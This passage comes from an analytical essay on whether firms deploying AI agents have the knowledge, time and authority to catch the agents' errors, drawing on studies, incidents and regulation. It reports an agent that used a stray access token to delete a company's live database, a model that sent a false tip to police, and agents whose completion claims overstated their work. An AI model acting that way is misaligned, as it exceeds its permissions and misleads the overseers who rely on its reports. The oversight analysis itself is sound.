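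Knowledge may also improve the chance of acting, because a clerk who can explain what is wrong is more likely to persuade a manager to hold the payment. The formula therefore can't be split into one factor that depends on knowledge and two that don't.

### More work than reviewers can read

Suppose the clerk needs five minutes to compare an invoice with its order and receipt. She can check 90 payments in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, less than a quarter of her 400. She has to approve the rest without checking them or let them pile up.

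*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case at a software company, using company records on 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer told them to double their output within a year with the help of AI. The company measured output in merged pull requests, which are code changes that colleagues normally review before they are accepted. By April 2026 the average active developer was producing 44 a month, up from 21 in early 2025.

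The number of pull requests more than tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, so the number per reviewer about doubled. The share that at least one human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that received a written comment from a human fell from 39 to 21 per cent. Automated reviewers covered most of the difference. Before the target, about 11 of every 100 pull requests had no human review. Afterward, there were 310 pull requests for every 100 before, and about 99 of those 310 had no human review, roughly nine times as many.

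The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many without comment as before. Reviewers are unlikely to have forgotten that much about code in a few months, so the heavier load explains the change better than a loss of knowledge. The automated reviewers may also have made the obvious comments first, leaving people less to add.

It is unclear whether the thinner review did any harm. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were not especially likely to open a bug fix in the two weeks after merging AI-written code. Automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or people may never have caught much. But developers reverse a change only after someone has noticed a problem with it, so the reversal rate depends on people's ability to notice problems, which is the ability in question.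 He and colleagues say that this measure misses defects, incidents and hard-to-maintain code, and they conclude only that quality did not suddenly drop.

Public projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines pull requests from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, a rate that hardly changed from early 2024. The rate for pull requests with signs of AI was typically about 8 percentage points lower. Weighting the figures by contributor removes that gap, which suggests that a few very prolific people account for it.

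The review rate for the group the paper calls "fleet operators" fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, to below 30 per cent. Even at the start, colleagues reviewed this group's work less often than other people's. The fall is consistent with the view that volume overwhelms reviewers, but the figures count formal reviews and don't measure how many errors those reviews caught.

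Repetition can wear reviewers down even when they have time for each decision. Anthropic showed testers planted dangerous commands, and the testers refused fewer of them late in a session, when they are very unlikely to have become less knowledgeable.

### What a target rewards

The software company's target counted merged pull requests. A reviewer who spent an hour finding a defect added nothing to that count and delayed a colleague's contribution to it. AI-written changes already took about 20 per cent longer than others to go from first human review to merging. Late in the study, the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, which shortened the wait.

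He and his colleagues point out that the company's measure of success recorded the faster output but not the change in who was checking it. They recommend setting targets for how much code people review and how thoroughly, and deciding in advance which changes may go through without human review.

The target may not have caused the thinner reviews. Output barely changed when the company announced the target and rose later, as developers used AI more, so the extra volume might have overwhelmed reviewers anyway. To separate the effects of the target and the volume, we would need a similar company whose developers adopted AI without a target, but this study covers only one company.

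Incentives can still lead a knowledgeable overseer to let an agent's errors through, because stopping the agent causes trouble immediately. If the wholesaler's clerk holds a correct payment, the supplier complains that week, whereas a wrong payment she approves may go unnoticed for months, and some errors will never be found. The executives in charge of Canada's Phoenix pay system knew about its major defects and launched it anyway, at least partly to keep to the schedule.

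### Records that are long but not informative

Reviewers may have time and still be unable to follow what the agent did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. Twelve employees of a large technology company took part in each study. The agent's interface listed its steps, with summaries and screenshots.

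In the first study, one task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent could not find the child's ticket price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. Checking a ticket price takes no special expertise, so the others probably missed the error because the record was long and tedious. One of them saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but decided, "I'm just gonna trust it."

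The second study tried three shorter summaries of the agent's work. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39 per cent of the time with a flowchart of its steps, 52 per cent with a text that cited its evidence, and 65 per cent with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain part of the difference. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart of the April payment would look reasonable too, because finding a receipt and comparing quantities are the right steps.

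For the third study, the researchers built the checklist into the full record and linked each item to the evidence. Twelve new participants judged four answers with the ordinary display and four with the new one.

| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements, out of 48 | 35 | 37 |
| Average time when they found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

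The new display helped people find errors faster but hardly improved their accuracy, and it made them more confident about the errors they missed. With so few participants, even the time saving could be due to chance. If it is real, reviewers could examine about 18 per cent more actions in the same time, which would make them more likely to look at any given action. Their greater confidence might cancel this gain if it led them to stop checking sooner.

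Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks beside completed requirements contributed to the false confidence. The ticks were based on the agent's own account, so a requirement it wrongly claimed to have met would also get one. Participants could also use the browser freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden some of the new display's benefit. The studies are good evidence that people review long records poorly, but they don't show that better displays can't help.

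### Nine seconds to intervene

In April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. According to the company's founder, the agent was doing routine work on a test system when it ran into a problem with its credentials. It tried to fix the problem by using an access token it had found in an unrelated file to delete a storage volume, which took nine seconds.

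Nobody at PocketOS had to approve the deletion, so the chance that anyone would look at it was practically zero, and so was the chance of catching the error. On this view, the company lacked an approval step, since anyone there would already have known not to delete its customers' data. Someone watching at that moment would still have had only seconds to act.

But the company could have prevented the deletion before the agent started. The founder said that they had created the token to manage web domains, so nobody there had known it could delete data. Someone who understood the hosting company's permissions might have restricted the token or kept it away from the agent. The company lacked access and time during the run, but its failure in setting up the agent came partly from a lack of knowledge. This is the founder's account, and he had an obvious interest in showing that his suppliers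 should have warned him.

An approval step would not have helped much more if the approver had no authority to refuse. The departments that warned about Phoenix's data beforehand had no power to stop the launch. If the wholesaler's clerk can only comment on a payment that will go out anyway, her chance of acting is near zero, and neither training nor free time will make up for her lack of authority.

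### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Some critics doubt that people could oversee automated systems well even with time, clear records and authority. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws, guidance documents and similar policies from around the world. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, fourteen emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that all three approaches rely on abilities that people have mostly failed to show in experiments and in practice.

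Organizations can easily satisfy a rule against purely automated decisions by having someone rubber-stamp them. Giving people real discretion does not solve the problem, because they tend to override algorithms in the wrong cases. In several American jurisdictions, judges often rejected an algorithm's advice to release defendants before trial, which increased the number detained.

The policies that demand meaningful involvement expect overseers to understand the algorithm and avoid relying on it too much. Yet explanations can make people trust a recommendation more even when it is wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated system, persists after training and explicit instructions to check its output. Green adds that agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to judge its predictions, which he considers harder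 than making a prediction unaided.

Green also objects that oversight policies make faulty systems look safe and shift the blame to the people operating them. Detroit police arrested a man because of a clearly incorrect facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green holds the chief and the companies that supplied the system more responsible than the detectives, since they had chosen to use it.

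Green proposes institutional oversight instead. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to justify it in writing and show that people can oversee it effectively. The evidence would come from experiments, first with members of the public and then with the staff who would use the system. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Green would also ban some uses outright and require the agency to keep monitoring how people work with the systems it adopted.

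If nobody can recognise an algorithm's errors reliably, it matters little which firm knows more, but people do differ in how well they recognise them. In the mammogram experiment, experience helped radiologists resist wrong advice, but not reliably. This supports Green's warning against assuming that an expert in the loop is enough.

Much of Green's evidence also concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. A judge can't look up the answer, whereas the wholesaler's clerk can open the receipt and read the date. Agents make many errors that can be checked this way, so people may be better at overseeing agents than at judging risk scores. Green mentions that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and he treats the possible gains from better design as an open question.

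His proposal would still require knowledge, but from different people. Somebody has to know the work well enough to design a realistic experiment and judge whether the staff did an adequate job. The wholesaler has no voters to consult, but its directors could ask to see such evidence before they allow the agent to pay suppliers. They would learn very little about deliveries in instalments from a test that used only whole orders.

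### The oversight gap

A firm's oversight can become inadequate without anyone there knowing less than before. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, offer a vocabulary for this. They write about AI companies that use AI in their own research, but their terms suit any deployer:

- Oversight capacity is the ability to oversee the work. It includes expertise as well as resources such as staff time and monitoring tools.
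- Oversight achieved is how far the organisation understands and controls the work in practice.
- Oversight demand is how much oversight the work needs.
- The oversight gap is the difference between the oversight demanded and the oversight achieved.

A company can fail to use the capacity it has, for instance because it wants to save money or is careless. Knowledge about AI is not enough for oversight. Anthropic has as much such knowledge as almost any organisation, yet the dates in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) show that it took nearly twelve weeks to detect and report a false murder tip that one of its models had sent to a Philadelphia police website.

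Demand for oversight can also grow faster than capacity. At the software company, the gap could have widened even if every reviewer had remained as skilled and careful as before. Demand rises if agents make more errors or take on decisions with more at stake. It falls if agents become more reliable, and agents may add to capacity by freeing staff from routine work or helping to check other agents. Chan and colleagues don't claim to know which effect will be larger, but they propose 14 measures that would help to find out.

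Automation may also reduce capacity by eroding skills, as Bainbridge feared. Over several years, the effects of workload and knowledge are hard to separate, because a clerk with too little time to investigate errors also learns less from them.

### Telling one limit from another

Oversight capacity combines expertise with resources, so a firm couldn't tell from a low score whether to hire an accountant or give its current clerk more time. To find out, the firm has to change one thing and see whether reviewers catch more errors.

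| What the firm changes | Likely limit if reviewers then catch more errors |
|---|---|
| Gives each reviewer fewer approvals | Time or fatigue |
| Presents the same evidence more clearly | Readability of the agent's records |
| Lets reviewers stop an action without permission | Authority |
| Stops judging reviewers by speed | Rewards |
| Uses reviewers who know the work better, under the same conditions | Knowledge |

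Three of the measures that Chan and colleagues propose would help. The first is a controlled test in which an AI system deliberately misbehaves and the company records how often its oversight catches this. A company could repeat the test with different reviewers or workloads. The second tracks how staff spend their time, which shows whether they have any left for reviewing. The third records defects in AI-generated work by how much review the work received.

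If most defects are in work that nobody examined, the firm probably lacks the time or willingness to review it. If work that people examined at length has almost as many defects as unexamined work, more time is unlikely to help, and the reviewers may lack knowledge or usable records. This comparison can mislead, because a sensible firm gives its most difficult work the longest review. Randomly assigning some work to longer or shorter review would avoid that problem.

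The kinds of errors that reviewers miss also provide clues to the cause. A tired clerk should miss more of every kind as the day goes on. A clerk who doesn't know about deliveries in instalments should miss reused receipts throughout the day but catch most wrong prices. The firm can also give reviewers a payment they wrongly approved, with all the records and unlimited time. Those who now see the error probably didn't look properly the first time. If reviewers say they noticed the error but approved the payment anyway, the firm should look at their authority and rewards.

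A single test is not enough. With the invented numbers, the rushed expert would catch about 3 of 30 errors and the unhurried novice about 5, so a manager might reasonably conclude that both are poor reviewers. If the firm cut the expert's workload to match the novice's, she would catch about 15.

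## Whether the missing knowledge can be bought, borrowed or automated

A firm whose reviewers lack the knowledge to catch an agent's errors could try to get that knowledge from outside. Cohen and Levinthal considered hiring, consulting contracts and buying companies, and judged their effectiveness "somewhat limited". Outsiders can bring technical expertise, but using it also takes people who know the firm's needs, procedures and business relationships. Much of this knowledge is unwritten, so people learn it only by working there.

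Cohen and Levinthal add that some people need both kinds of knowledge. They quote an argument that Bell Labs should stay inside the telephone company AT&T because its researchers had to understand the company's problems as well as the latest science. They also cite a 1982 study by Lee and Allen, which found that new technical staff took considerable time to integrate.

Their claim covers only knowledge that a firm must combine with its other activities. Checking an agent that translates product leaflets takes little knowledge of the firm, so an outside translator could do it. An outsider checking an agent that pays suppliers would need to know how each supplier delivers.

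### Hires, consultants, vendors and auditors

No study seems to compare these options for overseeing AI agents, so the table is an inference from Cohen and Levinthal's argument and from cases such as Canada's Phoenix pay system.

| Source | What it supplies | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| New employee | Accounting or AI skills that stay in the firm | How this firm's suppliers and records behave, at least at first |
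| Consultant | Experience of similar projects elsewhere | Local detail; the consultant also takes away whatever they learn |
| Monitoring by the agent's vendor | How the agent fails across many customers | Whether an ordinary-looking action is right for this customer |
| Outside auditor | Independence and knowledge of accepted standards | Errors outside the sample, and often the chance to prevent harm |

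A bookkeeper hired from another company would know that a receipt can support only one payment. If she opened the receipt for the April valves, she would probably hold the payment, even though she had never heard of the supplier. She would not know which suppliers to watch, but her new colleagues could tell her. The wholesaler would find it harder to hire a programmer for its web shop, because nobody there could tell whether a confident candidate was any good.

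A vendor that runs the same agent for thousands of customers can see patterns that no single customer could. It might notice that the agent reuses old records more often after an update. But the vendor would see the April payment as a successful match unless someone there thought to search for receipts used twice. The vendor also has a commercial interest in finding that its agent works well.

Auditors are more independent, but they depend on what the firm lets them see. Passi and Singh advise deployers to require independent review and access to the records of any incident. An audit also needs a reader who understands it, and the outside review of Phoenix apparently did not have one.

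### The intelligent customer in nuclear regulation

Operators of nuclear sites rely heavily on contractors, and regulators have had to decide how much the operators themselves must still know. Inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation use its *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024) to judge this. A licensee, the company licensed to run a site, may contract out work that affects safety but remains responsible for it. It must therefore be an "intelligent customer", able to recognise when it needs work done, specify the work, set suitable standards, supervise the work and decide whether to accept the result.

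If contractors prepare the licensee's safety case, the documented argument that a plant is safe, the licensee's own staff need not be able to do the detailed analysis. But they must be able to check that the contractor used a suitable method and the right data, understand the limits of the analysis and challenge it. They should also be able to lead the presentation of the safety case to the regulator.

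ONR considers directly employed staff generally the most secure source of this knowledge, but it also accepts "embedded" contractors. These contractors go through the licensee's own induction and competence checks and work under its arrangements, much like employees. ONR never counts the plant's designer as such a source, however long the designer stays involved. As a new plant approaches operation, ONR expects the designer's role to shrink and the licensee's own knowledge to grow.

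By the same logic, monitoring by an agent's vendor would help a deployer but would not count towards the deployer's own capability, though the knowledge of a consultant who spent a year in the accounts department might.

To look beyond the written policy, inspectors can pick a piece of contracted work and ask the licensee how it decided that it needed outside help, where the specification came from, why it chose that contractor and how it judged the result. They check that the licensee has named the posts responsible and shown that the people in them are competent. They also ask what would happen if someone left. ONR pays particular attention to roles that only one person can fill. The wholesaler's experienced clerk holds such a role. Licensees should also check their own arrangements through self-assessment, internal audit and, where appropriate, external assurance.

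According to ONR, decisions about contractors contributed directly to several accidents, including the Buncefield oil depot fire in 2005 and the Deepwater Horizon explosion in 2010. These accidents explain why regulators care, but they don't show how many others the doctrine has prevented. A wholesaler could not afford a nuclear operator's arrangements. But ONR lets licensees match their oversight to the risk, and a small firm could do the same by making sure someone on staff can explain why the agent is allowed to pay £10,000 without asking anyone.

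### Why engine makers know more than they make

Aircraft engine makers have kept similar knowledge without a regulator defining it for them. In *Knowledge specialization, organizational coupling, and the boundaries of the firm*, Brusoni, Prencipe and Pavitt (2001) studied engine control systems and found that companies need to know more than their own production requires, because the technologies behind different parts improve at different speeds and the parts can affect one another in ways nobody predicted. A company that stops making a part may therefore still need to understand it.

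Prencipe (2004), in *Change, Coordination, and Capabilities*, used interviews and patents to compare the three largest aircraft engine makers, called A, B and C. A and C greatly reduced their part in developing the external gearbox because it was a mature product with capable specialist suppliers. In the 1990s all three companies launched much larger engines for the Boeing 777, and the gearboxes at A and C began to fail. In one case, bearings seized because of poor lubrication and airlines had to ground aircraft. C's technical director said, "We kept outsourcing gearboxes, and we have lost the ability to integrate them!" B, which had used a supplier within its own group, did not have these problems.

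Company A and its supplier had worked as partners, with their development teams in the same place. This close contact with a knowledgeable supplier evidently did not make up for the knowledge A had lost. Neither company had much reason to notice the loss while the engines stayed roughly the same size. A deployer could likewise have little reason to notice lost knowledge until its suppliers change how they deliver.

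Company C's experience with control systems is more encouraging. C had always bought them, and when digital electronics replaced mechanical controls in the 1980s, it followed developments more slowly than its rivals and struggled to fit the new systems to its engines. It was close to lockout, but it then built its own expertise, partly through long-term partnerships with universities, and caught up without making any of the components. However, C had far more money for research than most deployers have.

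*Managing Knowledge in Loosely Coupled Networks* (Brusoni and Prencipe, 2001) discusses a similar case in computer disk drives. Like its competitors, Fujitsu bought components from suppliers, but it kept researching the whole system. When a new type of read head changed how the parts had to work together, Fujitsu adapted more successfully than its competitors.

This evidence comes from a few large manufacturers, and their patents show what they invented, not how well they inspected a supplier's work. But C shows that a company can learn to judge something it has never made, which is what a deployer needs to do with an agent. Prencipe also found that an engine maker might take on more of the development in some programmes to keep the ability. Matching some invoices by hand would serve the same purpose at the wholesaler.

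### AI as a store of expertise

AI models have much of the general knowledge that a firm might otherwise hire people for. Most models could explain, for example, that a receipt supports only one payment. An agent's explanations might also help a new clerk learn the work, though they are not a reliable record of what the agent did.

Local knowledge is harder to obtain. Pedota argues that once an AI model stores experts' unspoken skills, colleagues can often use them at almost no extra cost. One of his interviewees said this turns expertise into "a company asset rather than an individual asset". If the wholesaler trained a model on ten years of the experienced clerk's decisions, the model might flag the April invoice because she had held similar ones.

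Pedota accepts that colleagues mostly use such knowledge without acquiring it. How much they learn depends on how long they work with the model, how receptive they are and how well it explains its output. The model can also go out of date. If a supplier began shipping in instalments after the clerk retired, the model would have no decisions by her about that supplier to draw on, and perhaps nobody at the firm would notice the gap. Stored expertise would therefore be most useful while someone with the original skill is still there to update it.

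### AI reviewers and their blind spots

A firm can also have one AI system check another. AI reviewers read quickly and do not tire, which would help the wholesaler's clerk with her 400 daily approvals. *Automated Grader Agreement Ceiling*, an anonymous research note, reports that an AI grader agreed with human experts on complex work 66 per cent of the time, only five percentage points below the rate at which the experts agreed with one another. The grader was based on OpenAI's GPT-5, and its scores matched the experts' less closely when it judged work by capable OpenAI models.

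Several studies have found that models favour their own work. Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025) quotes an experiment in which models screening job applicants' résumés preferred those they had written themselves, even when the content was of comparable quality. The bias against human-written résumés ranged from 68 to 88 per cent across the major models. According to Cognitive Bleed's *AI Research Briefs*, GPT-4 chose AI-written product descriptions over human ones in 87 to 88 per cent of cases, and AI-written abstracts of scientific papers in 77 per cent, though the models in these tests are now old.

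Newer models may still favour their own work. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks that its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best averaged 65 per cent when judged by the standard Epoch applies to people. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met that standard on any task, although Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent. The models also preferred their own output to better human work. If the wholesaler's AI reviewer did the same, it might favour the agent's version of a payment over a clerk's correction.

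The preference may depend on the kind of work. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) tested four models on revising text to follow instructions, where anyone could check whether the instructions had been followed, and found little or no preference for the models' own writing. Epoch's tasks left more room for taste. Matching an invoice is closer to the checkable tasks, because a receipt either has or has not already been used to support a payment.

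Repeated self-review does not necessarily help either. IBM describes an experiment in which models drew pictures, looked at the results and kept revising them. In all eight scored runs, the final drawing was worse than the best earlier version. One model reviewed its copy of the Mona Lisa 22 times and did best on about the fifth attempt.

A reviewer that has no preference for the agent's work can still make the same mistakes. Suppose an agent makes 30 errors, and each AI reviewer catches 60 per cent of the errors it can recognise. In one case, the reviewers can recognise all 30 and miss errors independently of one another. In the other, they all lack the knowledge to recognise the same 15.

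| Number of AI reviewers | Caught if they can recognise all 30 errors | Caught if they can recognise only 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 9 |
| 2 | 25 | 13 |
| 3 | 28 | 14 |

In the second case, the firm can't catch more than 15 errors no matter how many such reviewers it adds. Using a model from a different company might help if the blind spot comes from how one developer trained its models. It would not help if only the clerk knows the missing fact, such as a supplier's promise by phone to replace 200 faulty valves. The firm would then have to give the reviewers that fact or have a person check those orders.

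### Who reviews the reviewer?

The best argument that AI review removes the knowledge limit is that a firm would need expertise less often. The clerk could test the AI reviewer every few months instead of judging 400 payments a day. An outside specialist could do much of that testing for many firms, since most bookkeeping errors are common to all of them. AI reviewers might also find local facts that staff have forgotten but the records still contain. For example, the warehouse's delivery history would show which suppliers ship in instalments.

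However, somebody still has to know which test payments are wrong. Checking whether two AI reviewers agree does not remove this need. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) shows why agreement is not the same as correctness. Two reviewers that approve everything always agree but catch no errors. Or suppose two reviewers each approve 90 of 100 items and give the same verdict on 90. They would agree on about 82 by chance alone, because both approve most items.

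An agent's report that it has finished is no better evidence. Jarmak describes 1,750 attempts by four models at 50 coding tasks. One model submitted work every time, but an independent check found that it had solved the problem in only 44 per cent of its attempts.

A reviewer is harder to judge when errors are rare. If 2 per cent of payments are wrong, a typical sample of 100 contains two errors, and missing one cuts the measured detection rate from 100 to 50 per cent. The wholesaler would need to collect many more wrong payments, and choosing realistic ones takes someone who knows how its suppliers behave.

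AI review therefore seems to ease the knowledge limit and change where it applies. The wholesaler would need much less of its clerk's time, and it could leave common errors to the AI reviewer with some confidence. It would still need her, or someone like her, to find the errors that the reviewer lacks the knowledge to catch. A firm without such a person can buy the same AI reviewer but can't tell how much it misses.

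### Giving the agent only work the firm can judge

A firm that can't get the knowledge it needs can give the agent less to do. It can restrict the agent's permissions, allow only actions the firm can reverse, and delegate only tasks whose results it can test, which amounts to relying on outcome control.

The wholesaler's £10,000 threshold sorts payments by size, not by whether the firm can judge them. If the supplier had billed £9,000 for an instalment, the agent would have paid without asking anyone.

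Suppose instead that the wholesaler divides its invoices by how they can be checked. Of the 400 it receives each day, 300 are for orders that arrived in a single delivery. Ordinary software can confirm that each of these orders has one receipt, that no earlier payment relied on that receipt, and that the quantities and prices agree. The agent may pay the invoices that pass. For the other 100, which include all invoices for orders delivered in instalments, the agent gathers the documents and a clerk decides whether to pay. The April invoice would reach the clerk with both receipts attached and their dates visible.

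At five minutes each, processing all 400 invoices by hand would take about 33 hours a day. An agent that needed no supervision would save all of that time. If the clerk needs three minutes for each of the 100 prepared invoices, the restricted agent saves about 28 hours, so the wholesaler gives up 5 hours a day, or 15 per cent of the possible saving. One clerk could do this work, and it would keep her in practice on the cases from which she learns most. The wholesaler also gives up some of the agent's advantage over ordinary software in handling unusual cases, though it could still use the agent to read invoices in any layout and find missing order numbers.

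To make mistakes easier to reverse, the wholesaler could send payments once a day instead of immediately. It could also limit automatic payment to regular suppliers, who can take an overpayment off the next bill. New suppliers would wait longer for their money, and the wholesaler might lose some early-payment discounts. A mistake can be reversed only if someone discovers it, so the wholesaler would still need its stock counts. Jarmak also recommends keeping the means of recovery out of the agent's reach. If the agent could edit receipts or delete the backups, the wholesaler might have nothing reliable to compare with its stock.

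Other restrictions would cost less. The wholesaler could keep barring the agent from changing bank details and also bar it from creating new suppliers, which isn't necessary for matching invoices. Passi and Singh suggest similar limits on the files and outside services an agent can use, and on its computing time.

The wholesaler does not have to keep these limits forever. Jarmak recommends widening an agent's authority one class of action at a time and not treating success in one class as evidence about another. A year of correct payments for single deliveries would not show that the agent can handle orders delivered in instalments. The clerk could compare the agent's proposed matches for those orders with her own decisions, and the firm could let the agent pay for them once its matches had agreed with hers in enough difficult cases. Some actions, such as changing bank details, should probably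 always need approval.

Drawing these boundaries takes knowledge too, because somebody has to realise that instalments are the difficult case. A firm without such a person would have to start from the results it can measure. Nobody at the wholesaler can judge the code for its web shop, so it might use the agent only for product descriptions and rent a ready-made checkout from a specialist company. It would have to do without any features the rented checkout lacks, while a competitor with one good programmer could let the same agent build them.

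## What the rules require and how to test whether oversight is real

A firm that has a clerk approve its agent's payments may have to convince a regulator, a court or its own directors that her approval is a real check. Legislators and bank supervisors have begun to describe what an overseer must know, but most of their rules either don't apply yet or don't cover agents like the wholesaler's. None of the rules discussed here sets a share of errors that overseers must catch, so a firm has to test its oversight to know whether it works.

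### Competence under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets its main oversight duties for "high-risk" AI systems and divides them between provider and deployer. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need.

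A provider can make understanding possible but cannot guarantee it. Even the best manual for a payment agent would not tell a clerk which suppliers ship in instalments, so much depends on what "competence" means in Article 26. The Act does not define the term, but one of its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) specifically mentions "an adequate level of AI literacy". The experiments on programmers and doctors suggest that knowledge of the work matters at least as much as AI literacy for catching errors. It is unclear from the text whether competence requires both kinds of knowledge, though a regulator could reasonably expect both.

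Xie and Cullen (2025), in *Beyond Procedural Compliance*, object that laws call for effective oversight without defining it as an ability people can develop. They propose teaching it at every level of education but have no data on whether this would work. Green's evidence suggests that telling overseers to stay aware of automation bias may not achieve much.

Article 4, on AI literacy, covers deployers of all AI systems, including those that are not high-risk. It originally required them to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, weakened this duty, partly to reduce the burden on smaller firms. Deployers must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level.

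The Act's definition of AI literacy, quoted in *AI literacy* by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, covers the skills and knowledge needed to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities and risks. This is mostly AI-relevant knowledge. Deployers must consider their employees' experience and the setting in which they use the AI, but a firm could probably comply by giving its clerks a short course on language models, even if none of them knew how the firm's suppliers deliver.

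The 2026 amendments did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26 but postponed both. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission may limit Article 14 for products if other EU law already provides equivalent protection.

### Agents outside the high-risk rules

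According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. Apart from regulated products, the high-risk rules cover uses in eight areas, including, according to the National Law Review, employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally be high-risk, but one that matches invoices, chooses adverts or writes code for a web shop generally would not. If the wholesaler operated in the EU, its payment agent would therefore fall under Article 4 but not Articles 14 and 26, however large the payments.

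General-purpose agents are harder to classify because the category depends on the provider's intended use. Gardhouse and colleagues describe draft guidelines from May 2026 in which the Commission would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider clearly excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant documents. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough if other documents indicated such uses were feasible and foreseeable.

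A deployer can also turn an ordinary agent into a high-risk one. If the wholesaler bought an agent for office work and changed its purpose to screening job applicants, it could legally become the system's provider and take on the duty to design it for effective oversight. The original provider would then have to tell the wholesaler about the system's known limitations and the ways it fails, and give it access for testing. But the original provider would not have to help if it had clearly specified that the system should not be turned into a high-risk one. A firm with no programmers could therefore take on a provider's duties without the knowledge a provider normally has.

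Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the Act's approach to oversight is poorly suited to agents, because developers intend them to work largely without people. They also note that model developers usually have more technical expertise, while deployers better understand how they will use the system. The Act requires providers to pass on some information, but a deployer still needs staff who can relate that information to the firm's own work.

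### How a court judged Uber's reviewers

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, is older and already applies to many automated decisions about people. It restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on this restriction in three linked cases against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. One case concerned four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud.

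Uber argued that people had made these decisions. According to *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, software first looked for signs of fraud, and two members of Uber's risk team then made the final decision. Internal protocols required them to examine facts beyond the software's findings. On paper, this was a more demanding approval step than many firms have.

The court did not accept the protocols as proof. For three of the drivers, Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the decision, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the drivers or heard their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that Uber had not shown the review was "much more than a purely symbolic act". Uber also produced no examples or figures for cases in which the team spoke to a driver before deciding whether to close the account permanently. The fourth driver had been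 given a personal interview, so the court found it plausible that a person had been genuinely involved.

Turner (2023), a lawyer who assisted the drivers' side, notes that the lower court had accepted Uber's account of human review, which suggests that even judges can disagree about whether a procedure is real oversight.

The ruling sets a useful minimum: a firm should be able to show how its reviewers affected the outcome. But the court did not test what Uber's reviewers knew about fraud. They may have been experts who kept poor records, while a reviewer who interviews a driver can still misjudge the answers. The wholesaler could satisfy a similar test by recording why its clerk held or released each disputed payment, without learning how many bad payments she missed. The GDPR also protects people, not companies, so it would not normally help a supplier whose invoice the agent wrongly rejected.

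In a later case, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber nearly €825 million in August 2026. CNIL, the French authority that worked on the case, reports in *Automated decisions* that the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in some suspensions for suspected fraud and some temporary and permanent deactivations for low ratings. Uber disputes this, saying that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations, according to a news report carried by Euronext.

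### Effective challenge in American banking

American bank supervisors have a more precise description of a good reviewer. Banks use statistical models to estimate, for example, the chance that a borrower will default, and they can lose money if a model is wrong or misused. In 2011 the supervisors asked banks to subject their models to "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people who can find a model's faults and get them fixed. This depended on the reviewers' incentives, competence and influence, which roughly correspond to their chances of looking at an error, recognising it and acting on it.

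The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of America's national banks, withdrew the 2011 guidance on 17 April 2026 and introduced a replacement written jointly by three agencies. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps effective challenge but describes it a little differently. Reviewers need appropriate expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the "organizational standing and influence to effect any change". The 2011 text also connected incentives with pay and corporate culture, which the new definition omits.

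Banks often buy models without getting the code or data behind them. Under the guidance, a bank should still understand the model's design and compare its output with actual outcomes, even if outsiders do some of the checking. This resembles the British nuclear regulator's idea of an intelligent customer.

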